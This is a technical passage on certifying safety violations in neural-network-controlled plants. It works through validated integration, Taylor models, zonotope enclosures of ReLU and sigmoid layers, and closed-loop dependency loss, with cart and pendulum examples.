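A certificate may start from a small box B of initial states instead of a point. If the resulting enclosure is wholly outside the safe set, every state in B leads to a violation, not just one, because the proposition applies to each state separately.

For the cart, let x₀ range over [0.99, 1] and v₀ over [−0.05, 0.05]. At 3 seconds, x is between −1.0781 and −1.0518, so every state in this strip, a tenth of the initial set, leads to a violation. If the strip is extended down to x₀ = 0.98, the enclosure at 3 seconds is inconclusive because its upper end is −1.041. But at 3.1 seconds, x is between −1.0830 and −1.0564 for the wider strip, so a single certificate covers a fifth of the initial set.

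A small box also solves a problem with rounding. The point (1, 0) is on the edge of the initial set, so a box drawn around it extends outside the set. The box still refutes the specification, because every state in it leads to a violation and at least one of them is an allowed initial state. The stronger claim then covers only the part of the box inside the initial set.

But even a small box can be too wide for a tool to reach a verdict. Ishii and Goldsztejn ran their bouncing ball 1,000 times from randomly chosen heights. When each starting height was exact, their tool proved the requirement in 238 runs and refuted it in the other 762. When they widened each height to an interval of width 0.01, it refuted the requirement in only 10 runs and was undecided in 867. *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (Ishii, Yonezaki and Goldsztejn, 2016) reports a similar effect for a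 rotating particle tested against a requirement with five separate conditions. The method decided all 1,000 cases when the one uncertain parameter had an exact value, but none when it was an interval of width 0.002. It therefore makes sense to certify a violation from a single starting point first and widen that point to a box afterwards.

Some verification algorithms use both regions of initial states and single initial states. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) describes one that covers the initial set with small regions and simulates from one state in each. It then widens the simulation until it contains every run from the region. If the widened set doesn't intersect the unsafe set, the algorithm declares the region safe. It reports "unsafe" only if the narrow enclosure of the single run lies entirely inside the unsafe set at some time. *Bounded Verification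 with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* (2015) proves, for an algorithm of this type, that when it returns "unsafe", at least one run from the initial set is unsafe.

### What to write down

A certificate is useful to other people only if they can check it without trusting the tool that produced it. For the cart, a complete one would be short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Specification | x in [0.9, 1] and v in [−0.05, 0.05] at the start; \|x\| ≤ 1.05 for 4 seconds |
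| Plant | x′ = v, v′ = u |
| Timing | a reading every 0.1 seconds; output takes effect at once and stays constant |
| Network | two ReLU neurons with inputs −x and x; output weights 1 and −1; no biases |
| Initial state | (1, 0) |
| Disturbances | none |
| Enclosures | 31 boxes, one per reading; the last has x in [−1.0703, −1.0702] |
| Violation | at 3.0 seconds, x is below −1.05 |
| Arithmetic | double precision, with lower bounds rounded down and upper bounds rounded up |

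Given the enclosures, a checker only has to confirm that the first box contains the initial state, that each box leads into the next, and that the last is outside the safe set. Because it doesn't have to search for anything, it can be a much simpler program than the tool. The last section before the conclusion discusses checkers that come with a machine-checked proof.

Realistic models need more care over details that a reader might take for granted. The benchmark of the cart with a rotating weight has three networks. For one, the control input is the network's output minus 10, and for the other two it is the output multiplied by 11. A file of weights that omits this conversion describes a different controller. Published equations can also contain errors. In VerticalCAS, the time until the aircraft meet should fall by one second each second. Sasaki and colleagues say so in their text, but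 their printed equation has a plus sign where the 2021 report has a minus sign. A certificate should therefore include the equations in the form that the tool used.

Recording the arithmetic matters most when the controller itself computes with few digits. *DSValidator* (Chaves, Bessa and colleagues, 2016) defines a file format for violations found in digital controllers. It records the violated property, the controller's coefficients, the sample time, the initial states, the inputs and outputs, and the number of bits before and after the binary point. The tool uses this file to re-run the controller under the same rounding and overflow rules. This test is stricter than re-running a plant simulation, because a digital controller on its own has no differential equation to approximate. Of 159 violations reported in quadrotor controllers, 158 recurred. The remaining one exposed a bug in the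 verifier that had reported it, which had ignored overflow in intermediate calculations.

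## Enclosing the plant's motion between two control updates

Between two readings, the network's output stays constant, so the plant follows x′ = f(x, u) with a fixed input u. A certificate requires extending the enclosure of the plant's state from one reading to the next. Guaranteed integration does this by bounding the error of each step and adding the bound to the answer. It builds on interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore pioneered in the 1960s.

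### Computing with intervals

An interval [a, b] stands for a number that lies somewhere between a and b. The rules of arithmetic come from the worst cases:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d],
[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c],

and the product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. For a function such as sine, a program takes the values at the two ends and checks for a peak or trough between them. If every operation follows these rules, the final interval contains every value that the formula can take.

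Computers can't store most numbers exactly, so each operation also needs outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Suppose a computer keeps three decimal places. It stores 1/3 as 0.333, and multiplying by 3 gives 0.999, so a check that the result is below 1 could wrongly pass. With outward rounding, 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334] and three times that is [0.999, 1.002], which contains the true answer, 1.

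Interval arithmetic also has a dependency problem: it treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate unknown, which is why x − x came out as [−1, 1] in the previous section. For x in [0, 1], the expression x(1 − x) lies between 0 and 0.25, but interval arithmetic multiplies [0, 1] by [0, 1] and returns [0, 1]. Rewriting the expression as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)², where x occurs only once, gives exactly [0, 0.25]. If no such rewrite is available, a program can split the interval and treat each piece separately, which gives [0, 0.3] with ten equal pieces.

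The problem is much milder for narrow intervals. For x in [0.5, 0.501], the rules return [0.2495, 0.2505], which is only about 0.001 too wide. Dependency therefore causes far less overestimation in a certificate that starts from a single state than in an enclosure of all runs.

### A rough box and a tight one

In each time step, most validated integrators first find a rough box that contains the whole motion, then use it to compute a much smaller box for the end of the step. Zhang and Yap (2025) observe in *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* that all validated integrators seem to alternate between these two stages.

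The rough box comes from the Picard operator. This operator takes any curve x(t) that starts at x₀ and returns a new curve,

x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s), u) ds.

The solution of the differential equation is the only curve that the operator leaves unchanged, so it is the operator's fixed point. A program doesn't know the solution, but it can guess a box B and test whether

x₀ + [0, h] · f(B, u) lies inside B,

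where f(B, u) is an interval bound on f over the box. If the test succeeds, the solution stays in B for the whole step. To see why, take any curve that stays in B. Its rates of change f(x(s), u) all lie in f(B, u), so the operator returns another curve that stays in B. Now start from the constant curve x₀ and apply the operator again and again. Every curve in the sequence stays in B, and because f is Lipschitz continuous, the sequence converges to the solution. B includes its own boundary, so the limit stays in B too.

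If the test fails, the program enlarges the box or shortens the step. Passing the test also proves that a solution exists for the whole step, which an ordinary solver does not check. Some equations have solutions that grow without bound in finite time, and no box can pass the test for a step that reaches that time.

The second stage uses a Taylor series. The first k terms, up to the power hᵏ⁻¹, depend only on x₀ and u, so a program can compute them almost exactly. The error from leaving out the rest is hᵏ/k! times the k-th time derivative of the state at some unknown moment during the step. The state at that moment is somewhere in B, so evaluating the derivative over B with interval arithmetic gives a guaranteed bound. Automatic differentiation produces these derivatives from the formula for f.

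### One step of the pendulum

The competition's single pendulum shows what these two stages give in practice. Sasaki and colleagues specify a mass of 0.5, a length of 0.5, gravity of 1, no friction and a control period of 0.05 seconds. Let θ be the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity. The equations are then

θ′ = ω, ω′ = 2 sin θ + 8u,

where u is the torque. Take the initial state θ = 1.1, ω = 0.2, which the benchmark allows, and a torque of −0.5. This torque is chosen for illustration and does not come from the benchmark's network. The second equation becomes ω′ = 2 sin θ − 4, and one step of h = 0.05 covers the whole control period.

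As a first guess, let B be θ in [1.09, 1.12] and ω in [0.05, 0.25]. Over this box, θ′ is in [0.05, 0.25] and ω′ is in [−2.227, −2.199]. Multiplying these ranges by [0, 0.05] and adding the initial state gives θ in [1.1, 1.1125] and ω in [0.0886, 0.2]. Both intervals lie inside the guess, so the test succeeds. A tighter guess of θ in [1.1, 1.105] and ω in [0.1, 0.2] would have failed, because the computed upper bound on θ would be 1.11, which is above the guess's limit of 1.105.

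A successful test produces a smaller box that is also a valid enclosure, so the program can apply the test's formula again to that box. This gives θ in [1.1, 1.11] and ω in [0.0891, 0.2].

For the second stage, differentiating the equations gives

θ″ = 2 sin θ − 4,
θ‴ = ω″ = 2ω cos θ,
ω‴ = −2ω² sin θ + 2 cos θ (2 sin θ − 4).

Keeping the terms up to h², the Taylor series gives 1.1072280 for the angle and 0.0893475 for the velocity at the end of the step. Over the refined box, θ‴ is in [0.0792, 0.1815] and ω‴ is in [−2.084, −1.978]. Multiplying these by h³/6, about 0.0000208, gives the remainders. Adding them and rounding outward produces the last row of this table:

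| Enclosure | θ | ω |
|---|---|---|
| First guess, whole step | [1.09, 1.12] | [0.05, 0.25] |
| After one application | [1.1, 1.1125] | [0.0886, 0.2] |
| After two applications | [1.1, 1.11] | [0.0891, 0.2] |
| End of the step | [1.1072296, 1.1072319] | [0.0893041, 0.0893064] |

The final box is about 2.3 millionths wide in each direction, and the true state, near (1.1072313, 0.0893047), is inside it. The rough box is more than 4,000 times wider in the angle, mostly because it has to contain the pendulum's movement during the step. This is why the previous section recommended checking a safety violation at an instant.

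Adding terms to the series tightens the enclosure quickly. The next term for the angle uses θ‴ at the initial state, and its remainder uses θ⁗, which is already bounded because it equals ω‴. With the same rough box and step, the width of the angle's enclosure shrinks by a factor of about 77, to about 0.03 millionths.

The next step starts from this box instead of a point. A standard formula adds three parts: the Taylor value from the centre of the box, the remainder over the rough box, and a bound on how far the other starting states can end up from the central one. Zhang and Yap (2026) use this formula as their baseline in *Taylor Tube Method for Validated IVP*. For the pendulum with the same torque, the third part widens the box from 2.3 to about 2.4 millionths, and the new remainder widens it further.

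In a closed loop, the torque u is also known only to within a small interval, because the network computes it from an uncertain state. An integrator can handle this by treating u as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero, as *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) does. For the pendulum, an uncertainty of one millionth either way in the torque adds about 0.4 millionths either way to the uncertainty in the velocity after one period.

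### The wrapping effect

A small box of starting states usually evolves into a rotated, stretched or slightly bent box. If the program draws an upright box around this shape, it adds corners that no run reaches. The next step carries these corners forward as if they were reachable and adds more. This growth is called the wrapping effect, which Moore identified early in the subject's history.

A pure rotation shows how much the enclosure can grow. Rotating a square by 45 degrees and drawing an upright square around it makes the sides √2 times longer. After eight such steps, the original square is back where it started, but the computed square has sides 16 times longer. Shortening the step, the usual remedy for an inaccurate simulation, makes this worse. With steps of 1 degree, one full turn makes the sides about 480 times longer, and as the steps shrink towards zero, the factor approaches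 e^(2π), about 535.

The wrapping effect caused the false overlap in the cart example, and it is also a problem for small initial sets. For the cart with a rotating weight, Dutta and colleagues used an initial box 0.01 wide in each of the four state variables. When they computed a separate output range for the network in each control period, the enclosure grew too large after two periods for the computation to continue.

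A run from a single state starts with no width to wrap, but each step adds a remainder that later steps wrap. In a plant that simply rotates its state, a remainder of 2.3 millionths would grow to about 0.001 after one full turn in very short steps. That is harmless if the run breaks the limit by 0.02, but not if it breaks it by only 0.0005, or if the plant also magnifies differences and makes many turns.

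### Lohner's method, Taylor models and zonotopes

Rudolf Lohner's remedy is to let the box turn with the flow. The program stores the set as a centre, a matrix whose columns are the directions of the box's edges, and a range along each edge. In the rotation example, the edges rotate with the square and the ranges never grow. At each step, the program recomputes the directions with a QR factorisation, a standard procedure that produces axes at right angles to each other. If it instead multiplied the matrix by the plant's linear map at every step, the edges would become nearly parallel when the plant stretches some directions more than others, and describing even a tiny new error along them would take very large ranges. Zhang and Yap report that experts regard Lohner's method as the best technique for controlling wrapping in boxes. VNODE-LP and CAPD, two established integrators, implement versions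 of it.

Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino used Taylor models instead. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, such as 3a − 0.5a² + [−0.1, 0.1] for a in [−1, 1]. The polynomial approximates how a quantity depends on the initial state, and the interval bounds the error. Because all quantities use the same variables, terms can cancel, which reduces both the dependency problem and wrapping.

For example, let x be in [0.9, 1.1] and write x = 1 + 0.1a. Then x² = 1 + 0.2a + 0.01a². A Taylor model of order 1 keeps only the constant and linear terms, so it moves 0.01a² into the interval:

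x² is in 1 + 0.2a + [0, 0.01].

Subtracting 2x = 2 + 0.2a cancels the terms in a and leaves x² − 2x in [−1, −0.99], the exact range. Plain interval arithmetic subtracts [1.8, 2.2] from [0.81, 1.21] and returns [−1.39, −0.59], an interval 80 times wider.

Taylor models also give a better version of the Picard test. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) describes how to extend the Picard operator to Taylor models, which is possible because a program can integrate a polynomial exactly. Applying the operator repeatedly to the initial state builds a polynomial in time and the initial variables. The program then guesses an interval for the error and applies the operator again to the polynomial plus that interval. If the new error lies inside the guess, the solution lies in the tube formed by the polynomial plus the guessed interval. This tube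 follows the motion, so it can be far narrower than a box that has to contain the motion over the entire step.

Even in a Taylor model, the error interval is an axis-aligned box, so wrapping can enlarge it in later steps. *TERA*, a Python tool for reachability analysis (Iraky and Sogokon, 2026), therefore uses Berz and Makino's shrink wrapping, which enlarges the polynomial part slightly to cover the error interval and then resets the interval to zero. Later steps then propagate the former error as part of the polynomial.

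Zonotopes are simpler. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of direction vectors g₁, …, gₚ, and consists of all points

c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζₚgₚ, with each ζ in [−1, 1].

A linear map sends a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, which the program computes by mapping the centre and each vector. Rotation and shear therefore cause no wrapping. But every new error adds vectors, so the program occasionally has to replace some of them with a box, which reintroduces a little wrapping. Nonlinear plants also bend sets, and a zonotope can't represent the curved shapes exactly. *Computing Flowpipe of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems* (2013) applies the same idea to guaranteed integration by using affine forms, which express each coordinate as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns.

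### The integrators in use

JuliaReach, one of the tools in the competition, uses an integrator called TMJets, which combines Taylor models with interval arithmetic. Three settings control most of its behaviour: orderT is the degree at which the Taylor series in time stops, orderQ is the highest degree in the variables that describe the initial set, and abstol is an absolute tolerance that controls the step length. According to the JuliaReach documentation, the defaults are 8, 2 and 10⁻¹⁰. For a run from a single state, orderQ matters little because the initial set has no width, but orderT matters a great deal, as the pendulum's extra term showed.

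The guaranteed bound on the final error is the computed error interval, which can exceed the tolerance. In a one-variable example from the JuliaReach tutorial with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, the interval grows from about ±1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ at the end of the first step to ±4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ by time 15.

TMJets validates each step with the package TaylorModels.jl. According to the JuliaIntervals documentation, the method is epsilon inflation, which slightly enlarges a candidate error interval and repeats the test. The package also bounds the Taylor remainder more tightly when the derivative in the first omitted term keeps the same sign over the whole interval. The error then changes monotonically on each side of the expansion point, so the package evaluates it at the interval's endpoints. Otherwise the package uses the ordinary remainder bound, as in the pendulum calculation.

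Flow∗ (Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, 2013) also computes Taylor models, and it can adjust both the step length and the order of the polynomials as it runs. CROWN-Reach, another tool in the competition, uses Flow∗ for the plant and its own method for the network.

CORA approximates the differential equation instead of its solution. *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* describes how to replace f by the first terms of its Taylor series in the state and add a set that contains the remainder. Keeping only the constant and linear terms turns the plant into a linear system with a small unknown disturbance, and zonotopes handle linear systems well. For the pendulum step, replacing the sine curve with its tangent at θ = 1.105 gives ω′ with an error between −0.0000225 and 0, as long as θ stays in [1.1, 1.11]. Over 0.05 seconds, this makes the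 velocity uncertain by about 1.1 millionths. CORA must then confirm that the angle stayed in that range, which is another Picard-type test.

Validated Runge–Kutta methods start from the formulas that ordinary solvers use. Xie and Alanwar explain that such a method computes a set containing the difference between the formula's result and the true state after one step, then adds this set to the result. For the classical fourth-order formula, the difference is proportional to h⁵, so halving the step size h divides it by about 32. The method needs a separate enclosure, much like the rough box, to cover the times within a step.

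### Tighter enclosures since 2025

With most integrators, the user learns how wide the enclosure is only after running the tool. If it is too wide, the user changes the settings and tries again, with no assurance that any settings will work. Zhang and Yap's 2025 algorithm takes the desired width as an input and, if the solution exists, provably stops with an enclosure narrower than that. It records every step and refines the earlier steps if the final box is too wide. The algorithm may have to shrink an initial box, but it leaves a single initial state unchanged.

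This is useful for a certificate, because an enclosure narrower than the violation margin always proves the violation. However, the guarantee covers only one control period at a time, not a whole closed-loop run, because the algorithm requires a smooth f and the input of a sample-and-hold loop jumps at every reading.

The algorithm also uses the logarithmic norm μ, which bounds how fast two runs can separate. If two runs start a distance d apart, their distance after time t is at most d·e^(μt). Unlike a Lipschitz constant, μ can be negative, in which case the runs approach each other and the enclosure can shrink. For the pendulum near θ = 1.1, μ is about 0.954, so the distance between two runs grows by at most 4.9 percent in one control period.

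The Taylor tube method gives an explicit rule for how short the steps must be for a curve made of Taylor polynomials to stay within a target error δ of the true run. For the pendulum's control period, with δ equal to one millionth, the rule gives more than 2,800 steps for straight-line pieces but only seven for quadratic ones. Most of the computation is then ordinary point evaluation, which is faster than interval arithmetic, although a rigorous version must still bound the rounding error.

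In their 2026 experiments, Zhang and Yap enclosed all runs starting in a box, so the results measure the benefit for single runs only indirectly. Over one step, the tubes cut the enclosure's volume by a factor of up to 2.24, but they made almost no difference for the Lorenz system, a chaotic model whose starting box was only 0.002 wide. Total computation time still fell from 1.75 to 0.27 seconds for the Lorenz system and from 19.3 to 7.1 seconds for a predator–prey model, but it hardly changed for the Van der Pol oscillator.

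*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026), by the same two researchers, reports narrower results than VNODE-LP and CAPD in all but one comparison. Its algorithm can split the initial box into many pieces, but this doesn't help when the start is a single state.

Xie and Alanwar's Chebyshev polynomials, which changed some verdicts from "unknown" to "proven", are also meant for wide sets. A Chebyshev polynomial spreads its error over the whole interval, whereas a Taylor polynomial is most accurate near one point. Xie and Alanwar call the Taylor series "unbeatable over a narrow enclosure", and a single run has a narrow enclosure. For a certificate of violation, higher order and better control of accumulated error are likely to help more than Chebyshev polynomials.

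### Which integrators also bound rounding

A remainder bound covers the error from truncating the Taylor series, but not the rounding error in the computation. To bound the rounding error too, the program must round outward in every operation, including those that update polynomial coefficients or the vectors of a zonotope.

TERA has the clearest guarantee. Iraky and Sogokon state that a valid enclosure requires correct rounding, and they obtain it from MPFR, a library that lets a program choose the rounding direction and number of digits. The implementation in *Covers for Initial Value Problem* uses ordinary machine arithmetic, which Zhang and Yap list as a limitation to remove later. Their theorems hold for exact arithmetic, so a box printed by the current program is not yet a complete proof.

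Sasaki and colleagues describe a "sound algorithm" for TMJets that uses interval arithmetic and a Taylor polynomial with interval coefficients. Interval coefficients can account for rounding because they can contain the exact values. But the results in the JuliaReach tutorial have ordinary floating-point coefficients and a separate error interval. Those results are rigorous only if the error interval also covers the rounding of the coefficients.

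Flow∗, CORA and validated Runge–Kutta methods are rigorous only if their software rounds outward throughout. A single matrix product in ordinary arithmetic removes the guarantee, regardless of the mathematics behind the method. Anyone who uses these tools for a certificate has to establish how the particular version rounds.

In the pendulum step, double-precision rounding would add errors of around 10⁻¹⁶, some ten billion times smaller than the remainder, so ignoring them would almost never change the verdict. Rounding matters more as the integrator becomes more accurate. With a series of order 8, the remainder can fall to about 10⁻¹⁶, as in the JuliaReach tutorial, and rounding errors are then as large as the remainder.

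## Enclosing the network's output and closing the loop

At every reading, the analysis passes the enclosure of the state through the network to get a range for the control input, which the integrator needs. It can do this one layer at a time, because each layer is an affine map followed by a simple function of one variable.

### Passing a set through a layer

A zonotope passes through an affine map exactly. Write the set as c + Gζ, where the columns of G are the direction vectors and every entry of ζ lies in [−1, 1]. The map Wx + b sends it to

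(Wc + b) + (WG)ζ,

which is a zonotope in the same unknowns ζ. The input z to each neuron is therefore a centre plus multiples of those unknowns. Its range [l, u] is the centre plus or minus the sum of the multiples' absolute values.

Clavière and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a tiny network. Its two hidden ReLU neurons receive −x₁ + 4x₂ + 5 and 3x₁ − 8x₂ + 6, and the network outputs −0.5y₁ + y₂ + 2, where y₁ and y₂ are the neurons' outputs. For the input (1, 2), the neurons receive 12 and −7, so they output 12 and 0, and the network outputs −4. If each input can vary by 0.01 either way, the first neuron receives values in [11.95, 12.05] and the second in [−7.11, −6.89]. The first neuron still passes its input on unchanged and the second still outputs 0, so the network's output range is exactly [−4.025, −3.975].

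ReLU needs an approximation only if the neuron's range has values on both sides of zero, where the graph has a kink. For l < 0 < u,

ReLU(z) = λz + μ + με for some ε in [−1, 1],

with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

This holds because the graph of ReLU is convex, so it lies on or below the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope λ. It also lies on or above the parallel line λz through the origin, because λ is between 0 and 1. The vertical gap between the two lines is 2μ, and λz + μ runs halfway between them. The new unknown ε gives the true value's position in the gap and adds one direction vector to the zonotope.

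Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, write the two constants so that they cover every range:

λ = (ReLU(u) − ReLU(l))/(u − l), μ = (ReLU(l) − λl)/2.

If l is zero or more, then λ = 1 and μ = (l − l)/2 = 0. If u is zero or less, both constants are 0. In either case the graph is a straight line over the whole range, so it coincides with its chord and the result is exact. Kochdumper and colleagues give the same approximation, but their printed formulas swap the lower and upper error bounds, which matters to anyone copying them into a checker.

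The approximation can be loose for wide inputs. If each input of the tiny network varies by 1 instead of 0.01, the second neuron's range is [−18, 4], which gives λ ≈ 0.18 and μ ≈ 1.64. The zonotope then puts the network's output in [−9.77, 2.5], while the true range is [−6.5, 2.5]. The zonotope's range is too wide because the lower line goes below zero for negative z, where a ReLU outputs 0. Plain interval arithmetic gives the true range here, so a zonotope isn't always tighter for a single evaluation. But a zonotope keeps track of the unknowns ζ, which helps over many control periods.

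### Sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent

The S-shaped functions curve everywhere, so their approximation always has some error. Trapiello and colleagues use

φ(z) = λz + β + γε for some ε in [−1, 1],

where φ is the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent and

λ = min(φ′(l), φ′(u)),
β = (φ(u) + φ(l) − λ(u + l))/2,
γ = (φ(u) − φ(l) − λ(u − l))/2.

The slope of an S-shaped function φ rises to a peak at zero and then falls, so on any range [l, u] it is smallest at one of the two ends. Let λ be that smallest slope. Then φ(z) − λz never decreases on the range, so all its values lie between those at l and u. The constant β is the midpoint of those two values, and γ is half their difference.

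For the hyperbolic tangent on [0.5, 0.501], the error γ is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, while the output varies by about 7.9 × 10⁻⁴. The error is at most about 0.19(u − l)², and a range ten times narrower has an error about a hundred times smaller. For a rigorous result, the program must also round outward when it evaluates the exponentials inside φ.

### Why a nearly exact input causes little error

A certificate usually starts from a single state, so the enclosure that enters the network is very narrow. A ReLU causes an approximation error only if the interval enclosing its input straddles zero, which is unlikely when the interval is narrow. Suppose a neuron's input varies by about 1 during a run and the enclosure leaves it uncertain by a millionth at each reading. The interval then straddles zero at roughly one reading in a million. In the competition's unicycle benchmark, the controller has 500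 ReLU neurons and takes 50 readings, for a total of 25,000 ReLU evaluations per run. By this rough estimate, only about one run in 40 would have any straddling neuron. With an uncertainty of a hundredth, every run would have about 250.

A straddling neuron also adds only limited error. The error term μ is at most an eighth of the range's width, which it reaches when zero is in the middle of the range. Splitting the set at the kink and treating each side separately avoids this error entirely. Kochdumper and colleagues note that this exact method can produce 2ᵛ pieces for v neurons, which is impractical for a large set, but a near-point set with one straddling neuron needs only two.

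Xie and Alanwar observe a similar effect in standalone networks, where small input perturbations keep each neuron's range within a nearly linear part of its activation function. However, narrow input ranges can widen as they pass through a network. In the tiny network, an uncertainty of 0.01 became 0.11 at the second neuron, and several layers with large weights can magnify it much further.

More elaborate approximations help less here than for wide sets. Kochdumper and colleagues fit a quadratic to each activation function and then bound the difference. For the S-shaped functions, they sample the difference at closely spaced points and add an allowance, 0.001 in their experiments, to cover the values in between. This allowance doesn't shrink as the range narrows, and in the example above it would be more than 5,000 times the error of the straight-line formula. A certificate should therefore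 use the straight line or a much smaller allowance.

### The loop as an algorithm

The analysis can now carry out the period-by-period construction that a certificate relies on. It starts with E₀, which is a single initial state or a small box of them, and repeats these steps for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

1. **Enclose the control.** Pass E_k through the network to get U_k, the set of possible control inputs.
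2. **Integrate one period.** Run the guaranteed integrator from E_k with a constant input from U_k to get E_{k+1}, the enclosure at the next reading.
3. **Test for a violation.** If E_{k+1} lies wholly outside the safe set, stop with the verdict "falsified" and save all the enclosures. Apply the same test at the end of any shorter steps that the integrator took within the period.
4. **Decide whether to continue.** If the time horizon has passed or the enclosure has become too wide to be useful, stop with "unknown". Otherwise go back to step 1 with E_{k+1}.

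An "unknown" result here applies to only one candidate run. The engineer can try again with a smaller starting set, a more accurate integrator or another candidate from testing.

Most controllers also convert the state before it enters the network, or convert the network's output before it reaches the plant, and step 1 has to include these conversions. In an adaptive cruise control benchmark, the network's inputs are the car's own speed, the gap to the car in front, the difference in speed and two constants. These are all affine functions of the state, so the image of a zonotope under this conversion can be computed exactly. The ACAS Xu controller converts positions into a distance and an angle, which is not an affine operation, and Clavière and colleagues enclose the result with interval arithmetic.

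Step 2 must enclose the solution of the differential equation, and some published methods do not. Trapiello and colleagues model the plant as a discrete-time update. Xie and Alanwar start from a differential equation, but their guarantees apply to the update formula of a fourth-order Runge–Kutta solver and omit the error set that a validated Runge–Kutta method adds at each step. Without that set, a proof of a violation would apply only to the simulator, not to the differential equation.

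### What separate analyses lose

The simplest way to build the loop is to connect an existing tool for the plant to one for the network and pass sets between them. The resulting enclosure is valid but can be very loose, because the tools represent sets differently and each conversion loses information about dependencies between variables.

Trapiello and colleagues give a small example of the danger. A plant takes two steps under the same held input u:

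x₁ = −x₀ + u, x₂ = −x₁ + u,

with x₀ and u both in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for x₁ and then [−3, 3] for x₂. But substituting the first equation into the second gives x₂ = x₀, so the true range is [−1, 1]. This is the dependency problem again, now spread over two steps that share one value of u.

A feedback controller creates a dependency of this kind in every period, because the control input is a function of the state. For the cart, one period under a constant force u is

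xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 0.1 vₖ + 0.005 u,
vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + 0.1 u,

and the network sets u = −xₖ. A cart that is slightly too far to the right gets a slightly stronger push to the left, which reduces the deviation. If the plant tool receives only an interval for u, it must also allow for the wrong combinations, such as the rightmost cart with the weakest push. Let the radius of an interval be half its width. The position's own radius then enters the next one with a factor of 1.005, when the true factor is 0.995.

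Schilling and colleagues, whose method JuliaReach implements, use Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, and convert between them at every reading. Suppose one coordinate of the state is

0.6a² − 0.5a + 0.4b + 1.7, with a and b in [−1, 1].

The linear terms go into the zonotope unchanged. The square term 0.6a² lies in [0, 0.6], so the method replaces it with 0.3 ± 0.3 and gets 2 − 0.5a + 0.4b ± 0.3. Doing this for every coordinate produces what is called a structured zonotope, the sum of an axis-aligned box and a zonotope with as many direction vectors as there are coordinates. It converts back to a Taylor model exactly, because the direction vectors become the linear terms and the box becomes the error interval.

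Their second idea is to replace only the part of the Taylor model that describes the control input. The state must be converted to a zonotope for the network, but it doesn't have to be converted back for the plant, because its Taylor model is still available from the previous period. Keeping that model, including its nonlinear terms, preserves the dependencies among the state variables from one period to the next. With this method, JuliaReach became the first tool to analyse all the benchmarks of the 2021 competition.

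Trapiello and colleagues point out that the method still loses the dependency between the network's input and its output, so the plant analysis no longer has the control input as a function of the state. They address this by labeling every unknown and using the same labels throughout the loop. If the state depends on ζ₁, the control input is also a formula in ζ₁, plus new unknowns for the activation errors, and the ζ₁ terms can cancel when the plant combines the state and the control input.

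Kochdumper and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, which extend this to curved sets. Their formulas also allow products and powers of the unknowns, such as α₁³α₂. Accumulated errors have their own unknowns, each of which occurs in only one term. The state and the control input share their unknowns, and the method stacks the two formulas without renaming anything. A quadratic approximation of a ReLU can also be much tighter than a straight one. Over the range [−1, 2], for example, the straight-line formula has an error of ±1/3, while Trapiello and colleagues give a quadratic with an error of ±1/8. But the number of terms grows with each layer, so the program has to merge small terms from time to time.

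The published timings suggest how much these dependencies matter when a tool encloses all runs. On the unicycle benchmark, JuliaReach had to split the initial set into 24 boxes and took 93 seconds, while the method of Kochdumper and colleagues took 3. On the cart with a rotating weight, the times were 2,040 and 13 seconds. The timings come from different computers, but hardware alone can't explain differences this large.

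When a run starts from a near-point set, replacing curved terms with a box widens the enclosure by an amount proportional to the square of the set's width, which soon becomes negligible. Breaking the link between state and control widens it in every period by an amount proportional to the width itself, so over a long run this matters even for a tiny set. Straight-line formulas with shared unknowns preserve the link, so they are often enough for a certificate.

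### Thirty periods of the cart

The cart shows how large the effect can be. The initial box has radius 0.005 around (0.995, 0), so it covers positions from 0.99 to 1 and velocities from −0.005 to 0.005. The goal is to prove that every run from this box is beyond the limit of −1.05 at 3 seconds, after 30 control periods. The run from the centre is then at −1.0703 × 0.995 ≈ −1.0649, which leaves a margin of 0.0149. The enclosure's radius in x must be smaller than this margin.

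Three methods are worth comparing. The first keeps an upright box for the state and a separate interval for the control. The second also re-boxes the state after each period, but uses the exact update matrix A, so the control remains a function of the state during the period. Its radii in x and v follow

r_x → 0.995 r_x + 0.1 r_v,
r_v → 0.1 r_x + r_v.

The third uses a zonotope whose unknowns also appear in the control. It multiplies the two direction vectors by A and never re-boxes them. The radius in x develops as follows:

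| Periods | Separate boxes for state and control | State re-boxed each period | Zonotope with shared unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.0134 | 0.0125 | 0.0070 |
| 20 | 0.0356 | 0.0318 | 0.0071 |
| 30 | 0.0946 | 0.0805 | 0.0061 |

Re-boxing multiplies the radius by about 16. The enclosure at 3 seconds is [−1.145, −0.984], which includes safe positions, so the proof fails. Simulating for longer doesn't help, because the cart turns back soon afterwards and the box keeps growing. The zonotope enclosure is [−1.0711, −1.0587]. This is entirely beyond the limit, which proves that every state in the starting box leads to a violation.

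The box method works with a smaller starting box. With a starting radius of 0.001 around (0.999, 0), the central run reaches −1.0692, a margin of 0.0192. Re-boxing gives an enclosure radius of 0.0161, so the proof succeeds by about 0.003. Separate boxes for state and control give 0.0189, so the proof succeeds by less than 0.0003. If the starting box must touch the edge of the initial set at x = 1, re-boxing can certify a starting radius of at most about 0.0012 at 3 seconds, compared with about 0.0088 for the zonotope.

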